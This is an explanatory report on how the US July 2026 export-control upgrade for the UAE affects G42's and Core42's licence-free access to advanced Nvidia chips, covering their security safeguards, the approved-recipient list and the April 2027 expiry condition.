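# The UAE's AI industry after the July 2026 US export upgrade: Core42, G42 and the April 2027 deadline

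## The companies, the chips and the American export rules

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven Gulf monarchies with its capital at Abu Dhabi, wants to become a major world centre of artificial intelligence. It has the money, land and electricity for very large data centres, but it does not make the chips they need. American companies design those chips, and the US government controls their export. In July 2026 the US government moved the UAE into a favoured category of its export rules and let two Abu Dhabi companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the US government gives notice otherwise. To keep it, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval.

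### Why the chips come from America, and why Washington controls them

Training a large AI model, or running one for millions of users, takes many thousands of specialised processors working together, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from the Californian company Nvidia. Three data centres under construction for Microsoft in the UAE, with 160 megawatts of power between them, would hold the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Researchers from CSIS and elsewhere wrote it after visiting the country in late 2024. The UAE embassy helped arrange some of their meetings, so what officials told them is best read as the Emirati case.

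China also makes AI chips, and Huawei, its largest telecoms equipment maker, was courting Emirati buyers at the time. But Chinese chips were worse, and Chinese firms could produce fewer of them. One Emirati official conceded to the researchers that Chinese technology was inferior, but said the UAE had to get advanced technology from somewhere. Several officials said America's lead was the main reason they were willing to break with China in AI. G42 has ordered from Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, but this gives it little independence from Washington, since all three are American and subject to the same export controls.

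Those controls target China. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has widened them step by step. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, military or civilian. BIS (2023) put the military aim first, saying it wanted to keep China from modernising its forces with critical American technology. In November 2026 it listed AI-assisted weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers.

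A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that his company was "just collateral damage" in this contest. That complaint has some merit, but Washington has specific reasons to worry about the UAE. China is the country's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023 by the UAE government's estimate. The Chinese and Emirati air forces trained together in Xinjiang in July 2024, and Emirati telecoms companies still buy from Huawei. US officials fear diversion, in which a controlled item, or the use of it, reaches someone the US government has not approved. Diverting most goods means physically moving them, but an AI chip can be diverted while it stays in a data center in Abu Dhabi, if an unapproved user in another country uses its computing power remotely.

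### What a licence does

An export licence is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods and technology need a licence, for which destinations and users. An exporter first finds the item's classification number. High-end AI chips fall mainly under 3A090 and the computers built around them under 4A090. The EAR calls these chips and computers, together with related hardware, software and technology, "advanced computing items".

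The exporter must then check the destination, the buyer and the purpose, because any of them can trigger a licence requirement. An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS and names the end users and the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that will receive the goods. Licence requirements also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers between parties within a single country. Many goods are eligible for a licence exception, a standing permission in the regulations that an exporter may use without applying if the transaction meets its conditions.

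BIS can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it, and the conditions for AI chips regulate much of how the buyer operates. The CSIS researchers saw G42 documents that listed inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and a duty to notify BIS of any breach. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expected licences for the UAE to ban Chinese-origin technology and personnel from the sites and to let American officials inspect them. Conditions can also limit quantity. A BIS rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the supplier ships to customers in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its customers and block unauthorised remote users.

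These conditions are the main practical difference between a licence and licence-free access. When a sale needs a licence, BIS can review it beforehand and set conditions. A buyer with standing approval must still obey the general prohibitions on dangerous uses and users, but BIS does not set conditions for each sale.

### Shipping a chip and renting one

Remote access means using chips in another country over a network, without importing them. Cloud computing ordinarily works this way, with the provider keeping the machines and selling time on them. For years American export law left remote access almost untouched, because the chips did not move and so nothing was exported. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not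 subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014.

Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the chips go to an office outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's branch in Dubai therefore could not take delivery of a restricted chip without a licence, but on the usual reading of the law it could rent the same chip from a nearby data centre.

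The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data-centre owners and operators also need a licence if they take on such customers after the chips have arrived. As Morrison Foerster explain, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Below it, renting to Chinese customers remains largely outside the new rule. The rule also exempts commercial recommender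 systems, such as those that online shops and social networks use.

### Country Groups and the UAE's old place in them

The EAR sorts countries into lettered and numbered Country Groups, which largely determine the licence exceptions an exporter can use. A country can be in several groups. Group A:5 contains close partners and has some of the lightest restrictions. The D groups contain countries that raise specific concerns, with D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

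Until July 2026 the UAE was in Country Groups B, D:3 and D:4. The July rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), describes the effects. Group B allowed exporters to use several licence exceptions, including those for low-value shipments and for certain software and technology. The two D listings removed or narrowed others. For example, a manufacturer could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati arms fair. Exporters also faced extra restrictions on anything meant for rockets or drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more.

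The missile listing brought the UAE under the AI chip controls. BIS has no Country Group for computing, so it attached its chip controls to existing lists and enforced the licence requirement for destinations in D:1 (a national security list), D:4 and D:5. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, for a time extended the requirement to the whole world on paper, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the new parts. The UAE, as a D:4 country, needed licences throughout. Its officials resented being listed with countries such as Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen, and one complained to the CSIS researchers of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors".

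The UAE is still subject to the chip requirement after its move to Country Group A:5. BIS exempts other A:5 countries, but it wrote the UAE into the requirement by name and excused only the UAE government and the companies on an approved list. *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns exporters that the better Country Group does not by itself free up chip sales.

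### G42, Core42 and their owners

G42, formally Group 42 Holding, is a group of technology companies that the Emirati government treats as its national champion in AI. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, who also oversees sovereign wealth reportedly worth $1.5 trillion. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao, who gave up his US citizenship to become an Emirati citizen. Chavez describes the company as effectively controlled by the UAE, despite its foreign shareholders.

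Core42 is the G42 subsidiary that sells computing. Its main product is "sovereign" cloud, a service for governments and regulated industries that want their data to stay in the country and under its laws. In July 2026 it partnered with e& UAE, part of the state-owned telecoms group e&, to offer domestic AI computing to organisations in the UAE and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *E& UAE and Core42 offer Sovereign AI Compute*. A sovereign service can still use American technology. Software firms that sell through Core42's public cloud build on Microsoft's Azure services, according to Telecompaper's *Core42 launches partner programme*.

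Talal Al Kaissi is chief executive of Core42 and acting head of global affairs at its parent company, G42, so when he speaks about export controls, he represents the interests of both. He previously spent nine years as a commercial adviser at the UAE embassy in Washington. Business Today Middle East's *Talal Al Kaissi, CEO, Core42; Acting Group Chief Global Affairs Officer, G42* (2026) credits him with structuring the group's partnership with Microsoft.

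Khazna builds and leases data centres, including the three for Microsoft. According to CSIS, G42 owned 60 per cent of Khazna and e& owned 40 per cent as of 2021. MGX is an investment firm with close ties to G42, but it is not a G42 subsidiary. G42, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and a state-backed AI council founded MGX in March 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon heads it. MGX was also one of the first four equity funders of the Stargate Project, OpenAI's plan for $500 billion of data centres in America.

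G42 has American shareholders but is not an American company. Silver Lake, a private-equity firm, bought a minority stake for about $800 million in 2021. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 in return for a minority stake and a board seat. Microsoft also supplies G42 with cloud software and is a customer for its data centres.

### The campus and Stargate UAE

Most of the chips at issue would go to the UAE-US AI Campus, which the two governments announced in May 2025 during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The campus is planned to cover ten square miles and draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Its first big component is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. The other partners are Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to Chavez, G42 provides the land, the money and the buildings,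 with Khazna the likely builder, while OpenAI and other American firms run the models and the cloud software.

Chavez uses the name Stargate UAE for the whole campus and says its first gigawatt will power around 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That number looks low, because a gigawatt would power more than half a million H100s at the ratio for Microsoft's three data centres, and a GB300 does not draw five times as much electricity as an H100. The figure probably describes an early stage. In *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the UAE Embassy promises the campus's first 500 megawatts in 2026, while EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, from late October, reports that 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will start up that year. Both may be right, since the Stargate UAE cluster is smaller than the campus.

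The main dates are these:

- April 2024: Microsoft and G42 announce their partnership.
- September 2024: the US government approves chip exports to a Microsoft-operated site in the UAE.
- May 2025: the US and the UAE announce the campus.
- 14 January 2026: the UAE signs the Pax Silica Declaration, a US State Department initiative on economic security.
- May 2026: the UAE's ambassador in Washington confirms a first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips.
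- 10 July 2026: the July rule takes effect.
- 19 July 2026: Core42 answers critics of the upgrade, in an article by Combs (2026), *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*.
- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect.
- 6 April 2027: G42's and Core42's approval expires.

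## What G42 conceded to obtain American chips, April 2024 to June 2026

In a little over two years, G42 gave up its Chinese suppliers, gave Microsoft a seat on its board, built its data centres around American security standards and offered to let US officials see how it uses its chips. The UAE government also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In return, by June 2026 G42 had approval to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, about a tenth of what Stargate UAE alone would need.

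### Huawei out, Microsoft in

G42 built its early infrastructure with Chinese companies, including Huawei. As American lawmakers grew more interested in its dealings with China, it cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for Microsoft's investment, according to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025). It removed Huawei's equipment from its operations, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

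Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. According to Microsoft (2024), G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, was between G42 and Microsoft, though they drew it up in close consultation with both governments. It governs their work on security, export compliance and responsible AI, and TNW reports that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 uses the technology. Microsoft needed export licences too, so Washington had an American company inside G42 with its own reason to monitor it.

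Hawkins and colleagues reported scepticism in the Pentagon about whether the break with China was complete, despite repeated Emirati assurances. Senate Banking Democrats make a harsher case in *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report mainly about an Emirati investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. They cite press reports that American intelligence officials had caught G42 passing on technology that China used to improve its missiles. They also suggest that G42 disguised its Chinese shareholdings by moving them to a new investment firm, citing a 2024 Bloomberg article about Lunate, another Abu Dhabi company, taking over G42's China fund. If the shares only moved from one Abu Dhabi company to another, that is a fair objection to calling it a divestment. But a shareholding in China is a different risk from Huawei equipment in a data centre,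 and the Democrats do not allege that the equipment stayed.

Microsoft benefited most at first. By November 2025 it had more than 21,000 Nvidia GPUs in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor reports that G42 won some licences of its own in 2024, but does not give the number of chips. However, CSIS found that G42 wanted 10 to 100 times the data-centre capacity in its Microsoft agreement.

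### The May 2025 framework

The Trump administration was willing to discuss numbers on that scale. On 15 May 2025 the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework, along with the five-gigawatt campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati side promised strict measures against diversion. The governments also agreed to tighten "know your customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the computing power. They reserved that power for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, the handful of companies, such as Microsoft, that run the largest clouds.

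Unnamed people who knew of the talks told Hawkins and colleagues that the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year until 2027, under a deal still being negotiated. G42 would get one fifth, or 100,000 a year, and American companies building data centres in the country would get the rest. The Senate Democrats describe the deal as a preliminary five-year agreement, so its duration is uncertain. Over the life of the deal, G42 could have bought the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, roughly four times its allowance under the AI Diffusion Rule.

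Under the May accord, the UAE would invest one dollar in the United States for every dollar's worth of chips it received, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The UAE had pledged the $1.4 trillion in March 2025, to be spent over ten years, but had not broken the sum down into projects.

Some administration officials disliked the terms. The American plan had at one point been about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country. When the number rose to 500,000, they felt the United States had not received enough in return, particularly on China, and that the security conditions lacked detail. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of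 the chips. He also argued that refusing Gulf buyers would push them towards Huawei, but the evidence for this was weak. Huawei had offered Emirati customers only a few thousand chips of an older model, plus remote access to better ones in China, and some officials took the small offer as a sign that it had little to sell.

### October 2025: licences for American firms only

BIS approved the first licences under the accord in October 2025, covering several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports to the UAE. All were for American companies such as Oracle, and none were for G42. A US official told reporters that the approval followed concrete Emirati plans for a matching investment. Further licences would depend partly on how those plans developed.

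G42 responded by advertising its security. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had built its safeguards to "meet and exceed license conditions". Sheikh Tahnoon and G42 executives had already travelled to Washington several times that year to make their case to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. But Semafor noted that G42's protocols already met industry standards, which left it few improvements to offer. Approval came about six weeks later, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington. Investment and diplomacy probably did more to win approval than any new safeguard.

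### November 2025: up to 35,000 chips

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy advanced chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, and gave Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, the same allowance. The GB300 was then Nvidia's most advanced product. Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) valued 35,000 GB300s at about $1 billion. The limit is measured in GB300 equivalents, so G42 could buy a larger number of weaker chips.

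Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about these requirements and would monitor compliance, which suggests that the two sides were still settling details after the approval. The department did not spell out the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are demanding or a formality. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a Washington think-tank paper, called for the requirements to be published.

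Some arithmetic shows how far 35,000 chips would go. Suppose that they fill about 100 megawatts of data centre. Each chip then accounts for about 2.9 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, networking and spare capacity. It follows that:

- Stargate UAE's one gigawatt needs about 350,000 chips, ten times the November approval.
- G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would fill about 290 megawatts a year, so Stargate UAE would use up three and a half years of it.
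- The whole five-gigawatt campus needs about 1.75 million chips, or three and a half years of the full national quota.

The result depends on what the estimate includes. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports an estimate by the market researcher TrendForce that a GB300 server with 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips need 68 megawatts, but TrendForce counts only the servers. Aigazine, a news site, estimates that 110,000 such chips need around 300 megawatts including cooling, storage and a safety margin, which is close to the ratio above. Later generations of chips may each draw more power, in which case a gigawatt would supply fewer of them.

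The November approval was too small on either count for the first stage of Stargate UAE, a 200-megawatt stage that would take 70,000 chips by the fuller measure and about 100,000 by TrendForce's. Chavez's figure of 100,000 probably describes this stage. Yet Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 now had the chips for the campus's first phase, and Peng Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the 200 megawatts online. American partners may be making up the difference. Oracle, a partner in the project, was among the companies licensed in October, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* interprets the reported allowance of 100,000 chips a year as open to G42, Oracle or both. Al Kaissi told Semafor that the campus would require "a lot more" chips than had been approved.

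### How the Regulated Technology Environment works

G42 announced that its new chips would run inside its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), the security and compliance system for its data centres that hold export-controlled American chips. Alex Trafton, now Core42's head of security, led its setup. He came from an American consultancy where he had designed national-security controls for technology transfers and foreign investments, according to his conference biography, AI Infra Summit's *Alex Trafton*.

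G42's interest in secure data centres began because the UAE saw US and Chinese laws as a threat to its control of its own data, Semafor reports. The US Cloud Act, passed in 2018, obliges American technology companies to hand over customer data in criminal cases even when they store it abroad, and China has similar laws. G42 began building systems to protect the UAE's data, and later offered secure facilities to Washington as a reason to trust it with chips.

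The safeguards work in layers. Semafor's account of G42's data centres and G42's own description of the RTE give these main ones:

1. **Hardware.** G42 builds the sites from the ground up with equipment from Western countries only, so that no Chinese component can contain a hidden way in.
2. **Separation.** It keeps the computing equipment physically apart from the cooling systems, security cameras and other machinery. An intruder who breaks into a camera should find no path from there to the servers.
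3. **Encryption.** The computing systems use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment.
4. **People.** G42 screens staff, visitors and customers, and limits what each may enter or use. It does not allow Chinese nationals to work at the sites.
5. **Monitoring.** Sensors and software record activity throughout the facility and alert G42 to anything unusual as it happens. A jump in a customer's use of computing power, for example, could mean that it is training a model large enough to raise national-security concerns.

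G42 says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security measures that American federal agencies use. This is a looser commitment than passing an audit against the catalogue.

G42 monitors the RTE itself. American officials learn what happens inside from the reports G42 must file and from any checks BIS makes. The licence papers that CSIS saw provided for inspections and notice of any breach. BIS can therefore inspect a good deal, but it has no live view. The physical controls make it hard to carry a chip out of the building, and the monitoring can reveal a very large training run, but neither can show whether an approved customer is secretly working for a Chinese company. Detecting that depends entirely on how well G42 screens its customers.

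G42 (2025) said that the RTE had won approval under BIS guidelines. The State Department also described it as "already operational" in spring 2026, so the evidence that it exists does not come from G42 alone. Neither statement shows whether the RTE's safeguards still bind G42 after July 2026.

### The common operating picture

G42 made a more ambitious offer on 23 February 2026, when it announced its "intent to develop and implement" an assurance framework for American chips, linked to the Pax Silica initiative. The framework centres on a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display of events that several commanders share. G42's version would show where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The system would check the chips' location and physical custody, update continuously and give regulators a channel for raising questions.

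G42 also said it intended to track the use of computing power cryptographically, down to the level of "tokens", presumably the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. In principle, records that G42 could not secretly alter would let an outsider check which workloads had run on a cluster without relying on G42's summary. G42 did not say how it would track usage this way, how it would verify a chip's location, or who in the US government would have access.

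The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* quotes him as saying the picture "could allow" American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. He described the plan as a voluntary pilot. A voluntary system is useful while G42 wants to please Washington, but it would give BIS less to enforce than a licence condition does. Helberg also spoke only of clusters that G42 owns and uses, which leaves out the four fifths of the chips that American companies would hold under the reported quota.

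The State Department was more guarded after an interagency working group of the two governments met on 26 March 2026. According to a statement reported in Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the department promised the UAE continued access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and said the two sides would hold more technical exchanges on how to carry out export controls and investment screening. It acknowledged G42's progress with the RTE, but said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" a common operating picture as an additional mechanism.

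The best evidence of what was running is this account, in which the RTE was working in late March 2026, the common operating picture was under discussion, and the cryptographic tracking was an intention. Several other accounts blur these differences. G42's press release of November 2025 mentioned a common operating picture "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration" three months before the company announced that it meant to build one. The phrase may have meant little more than a shared understanding in that release. TNW writes that G42 built the monitoring into its data centres in February. An article on the UAE Embassy's website, from May 2026 or later, describes the system in the present tense as giving American partners continuous visibility. G42 could have finished it that spring, but that would have been quick for a system it was still exploring in March, and the article does not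 mention a launch.

The Senate Democrats object to the arrangement itself. They argue that G42 owns the framework and can therefore shape the standard to suit its future purchases rather than to keep chips from China. The worry is reasonable, because G42 is building the tools used to monitor it. An American agency could address much of this worry by setting the specification and testing the records independently, but neither G42's announcement nor the State Department's statement commits either side to that.

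### How many chips had arrived by June 2026

The first confirmed delivery came almost six months after the approval. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said on 8 May 2026 that "the first batch of advanced chips" had reached the country and more were on the way. He did not say how many chips had arrived or who had bought them (Al Otaiba, *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, 2026). The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) did not give a number either.

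Al Otaiba's "first" probably refers to chips for the campus, because he mentioned the delivery directly after the November approval. It cannot mean the first advanced chips in the UAE, because Microsoft already had thousands there. Even if the chips were for the campus, they may not all have been G42's. A follow-up article in The National (2026) places the shipment within a wider national effort that includes Aleria, another Emirati AI company, which had closed its own deal with Nvidia in March.

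The number of chips G42 had received by June 2026 is therefore unknown. It could have received at most the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, unless BIS had issued it further licences without announcing them. Few if any of the chips can have been in use at Stargate UAE by then. Al Otaiba expected the campus's first 200 megawatts "very soon", but on 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed no working capacity at the site and expected the first two buildings to open that December. Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old, so the December date is an estimate.

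## The July 2026 rule and the approval that expires on 6 April 2027

In November 2025 BIS limited how many chips G42 could buy, and in July 2026 it removed the limit. The July rule took effect on the 10th, the day BIS made it public, and the Federal Register printed it on the 14th. BIS did not consult the public first, because US law exempts export-control rules from that step. It estimated that exporters would file about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of paperwork and $950. Those figures understate the change, because one approval can cover tens of thousands of chips, as G42's did in November 2025.

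### The reasons BIS gave

BIS justified the upgrade mainly by the UAE's value as a military partner. In the preamble, the explanatory text before the amendments, it cited decades of joint work against Iran and its allies Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It noted that the United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury". Operation Epic Fury was the name for the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). BIS did not describe the UAE's role in the strikes.

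BIS then called the UAE the United States' largest trading partner in the Middle East and a source of foreign direct investment "valued at over $1 trillion". That figure probably includes the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge, most of which it cannot yet have invested. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), added that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its own AI build-out with investment in American data centres.

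BIS also praised the UAE's export controls, calling the country a regional leader, and noted that it keeps an Export Control Officer there. It acknowledged that "illicit procurement networks" might use the country's favoured status and busy ports to divert American goods, and said the officer and the Emirati authorities watch for them. BIS gave no figures for inspections, seizures or violations. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, presents all these reasons as the agency's own account, which is the right way to read them.

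For the chips themselves, BIS offered little explanation beyond the May 2025 framework between the two governments. It did not mention the Regulated Technology Environment or the common operating picture, although G42 had spent much of the previous year promoting both. The rule also omits the quotas reported in 2025. BIS said only that licence-free access would come "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", and did not explain how it would ensure this.

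### Why the better Country Group does not free AI chips

BIS exempts other A:5 countries from the licence requirement for AI chips, so the UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 would ordinarily have lifted it for every buyer there without a Chinese parent company. BIS took special steps to keep the requirement in place, and these differed between two tiers of chip.

BIS rewrote the regulation for the less powerful tier of chips, marked ".b" on the control list. Unless the ultimate consignee and all end users are on the approved list, an exporter now needs a licence to send these chips to the UAE, which the regulation lists alongside the D groups.

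The more powerful tier, ".a", includes the GPUs that companies use to train and run large AI models, so it matters far more to G42. BIS did not change the regulation for this tier. It had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement for these chips against most countries, but never formally removed it from the EAR. In the preamble to the July rule, BIS said it would keep enforcing the requirement against the UAE, with an exception for the approved list.

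The paragraph that requires a licence for the best chips contains no exception for G42 or anyone else in the UAE, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) shows. The exception comes from the preamble and from the approved list, which lets the named companies receive chips "license-free consistent with" that same paragraph. Covington concludes, with some caution, that BIS intends the exception to work the same way for both tiers.

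This is unlikely to get an exporter into trouble, because the list is part of the regulations and the agency that would bring a case has published its position. But the UAE's licence requirement for top-tier chips now depends on the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration has promised to repeal. If BIS repealed it and went back to the old Country Group test, the test would not cover the UAE. BIS would have to name the UAE in the new text to keep the licence requirement.

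Elsewhere, the upgrade lets American companies support the UAE's drone programmes and opens more licence exceptions to exporters of goods with missile or chemical uses. According to Squire Patton Boggs, Emirati government bodies also appear to have become eligible for controlled cybersecurity items, including intrusion software and network surveillance tools, though BIS did not advertise this change.

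### The approved list

BIS trusts most A:5 countries as a whole, but it approves recipients in the UAE by name. The UAE belongs to none of the four international regimes that coordinate export controls on arms, missile, chemical and nuclear goods. The list of approved recipients in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), in the version in force in late August, had the same entries as the list in the July rule.

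| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies, contractors or grantees | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
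| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review its licence applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Any other company | No, unless BIS adds it to the list | No, unless BIS adds it to the list | Not applicable |

*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to check that the ultimate consignee and every end user, as well as the buyer, are on the list and that each has the right kind of approval. If G42 ordered servers for an unlisted Emirati company to own and run, the sale would need a licence. A customer who only rents time on G42's chips is probably not an end user in this sense, because on the traditional view of cloud computing nothing is exported to the customer.

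The American companies' entries cover all their subsidiaries, but G42's lists only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has its own entry. Khazna, which builds and leases G42's data centres, is not on the list. It can presumably provide the building while G42 or Core42 takes delivery of the chips, but the list's wording suggests it would need a licence to receive them itself. The approval for government agencies does not cover the telecoms group e&, Core42's partner in domestic AI computing, because e& is a state-owned company. Aleria, another Emirati AI company, also needs a licence.

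BIS said it gave the American companies the STA exception partly so that they could import security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, for the data centres they are building. G42 and Core42 cannot use STA. Exports of such equipment to them must qualify for another exception, or the supplier must apply for a licence, even when the chips the equipment protects don't need one.

BIS left the address column for G42 and Core42 blank. A note beneath the table lets the listed companies receive goods at any of their UAE addresses, but it refers only to goods shipped under STA, which neither company may use. This mismatch looks like careless drafting. In any case, BIS approved the companies themselves and did not tie their chips to a particular secure site.

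Licence-free buyers are still subject to the parts of the EAR that restrict dangerous users and uses. As Covington explains, exporters still need a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent. They also need one if they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use the chips to train AI models for a Chinese company with a military-intelligence or weapons purpose. However, the security conditions attached to individual licences do not apply to licence-free shipments, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

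### The promise to MGX

In a single sentence of the rule's preamble, BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon heads, for semiconductors and servers bound for the UAE. MGX is not on the list, so every shipment still needs a licence, to which BIS can attach conditions.

The promise's value depends on two loose phrases. For MGX, BIS did not use the regulations' standard term for lenient treatment, "presumption of approval", which eCFR's *Regional stability* uses for applications from several groups of countries. But applications "involving" MGX could include more than MGX's own purchases. A data centre that MGX finances and another company runs might qualify. Latham & Watkins see the sentence as a sign that BIS may favour other Emirati companies through its licensing policy without listing them.

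The sentence drew more political attention than the rest of the list. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

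### What has to happen by 6 April

BIS described the April deadline twice, in slightly different terms. The preamble requires the two companies to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April. Under Note 2 to the list, which does not mention U.S. companies, the approval "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice first.

The difference matters because Note 2, unlike the preamble, is part of the regulations. If G42 became an American company in March 2027, by whatever test, and BIS published nothing, the preamble implies that G42 would keep its approval without applying. Under the wording of Note 2, the approval would still end. BIS or a court might well use the preamble to settle the question, but Nvidia's lawyers would be reluctant to approve shipping a billion dollars' worth of chips on that basis, so G42 will want written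 notice even if it meets the condition.

Note 2 also gives BIS more freedom than the preamble suggests. BIS could extend the approval by notice, for a month or indefinitely, while G42 remained an Emirati company, and the note does not require it to give reasons. BIS did not specify what form the notice must take, but a formal amendment in the Federal Register would be safest for exporters, who need to know whether they can ship.

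Several law firms combine the two statements. Covington, for example, writes that the approvals will expire automatically unless the companies become American before the deadline. This fairly summarizes what BIS seems to want, but it omits that BIS can extend the approval even if they don't, and that a restructured G42 might still need a notice from BIS. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* follows Note 2 and mentions only expiry "absent subsequent notice by BIS".

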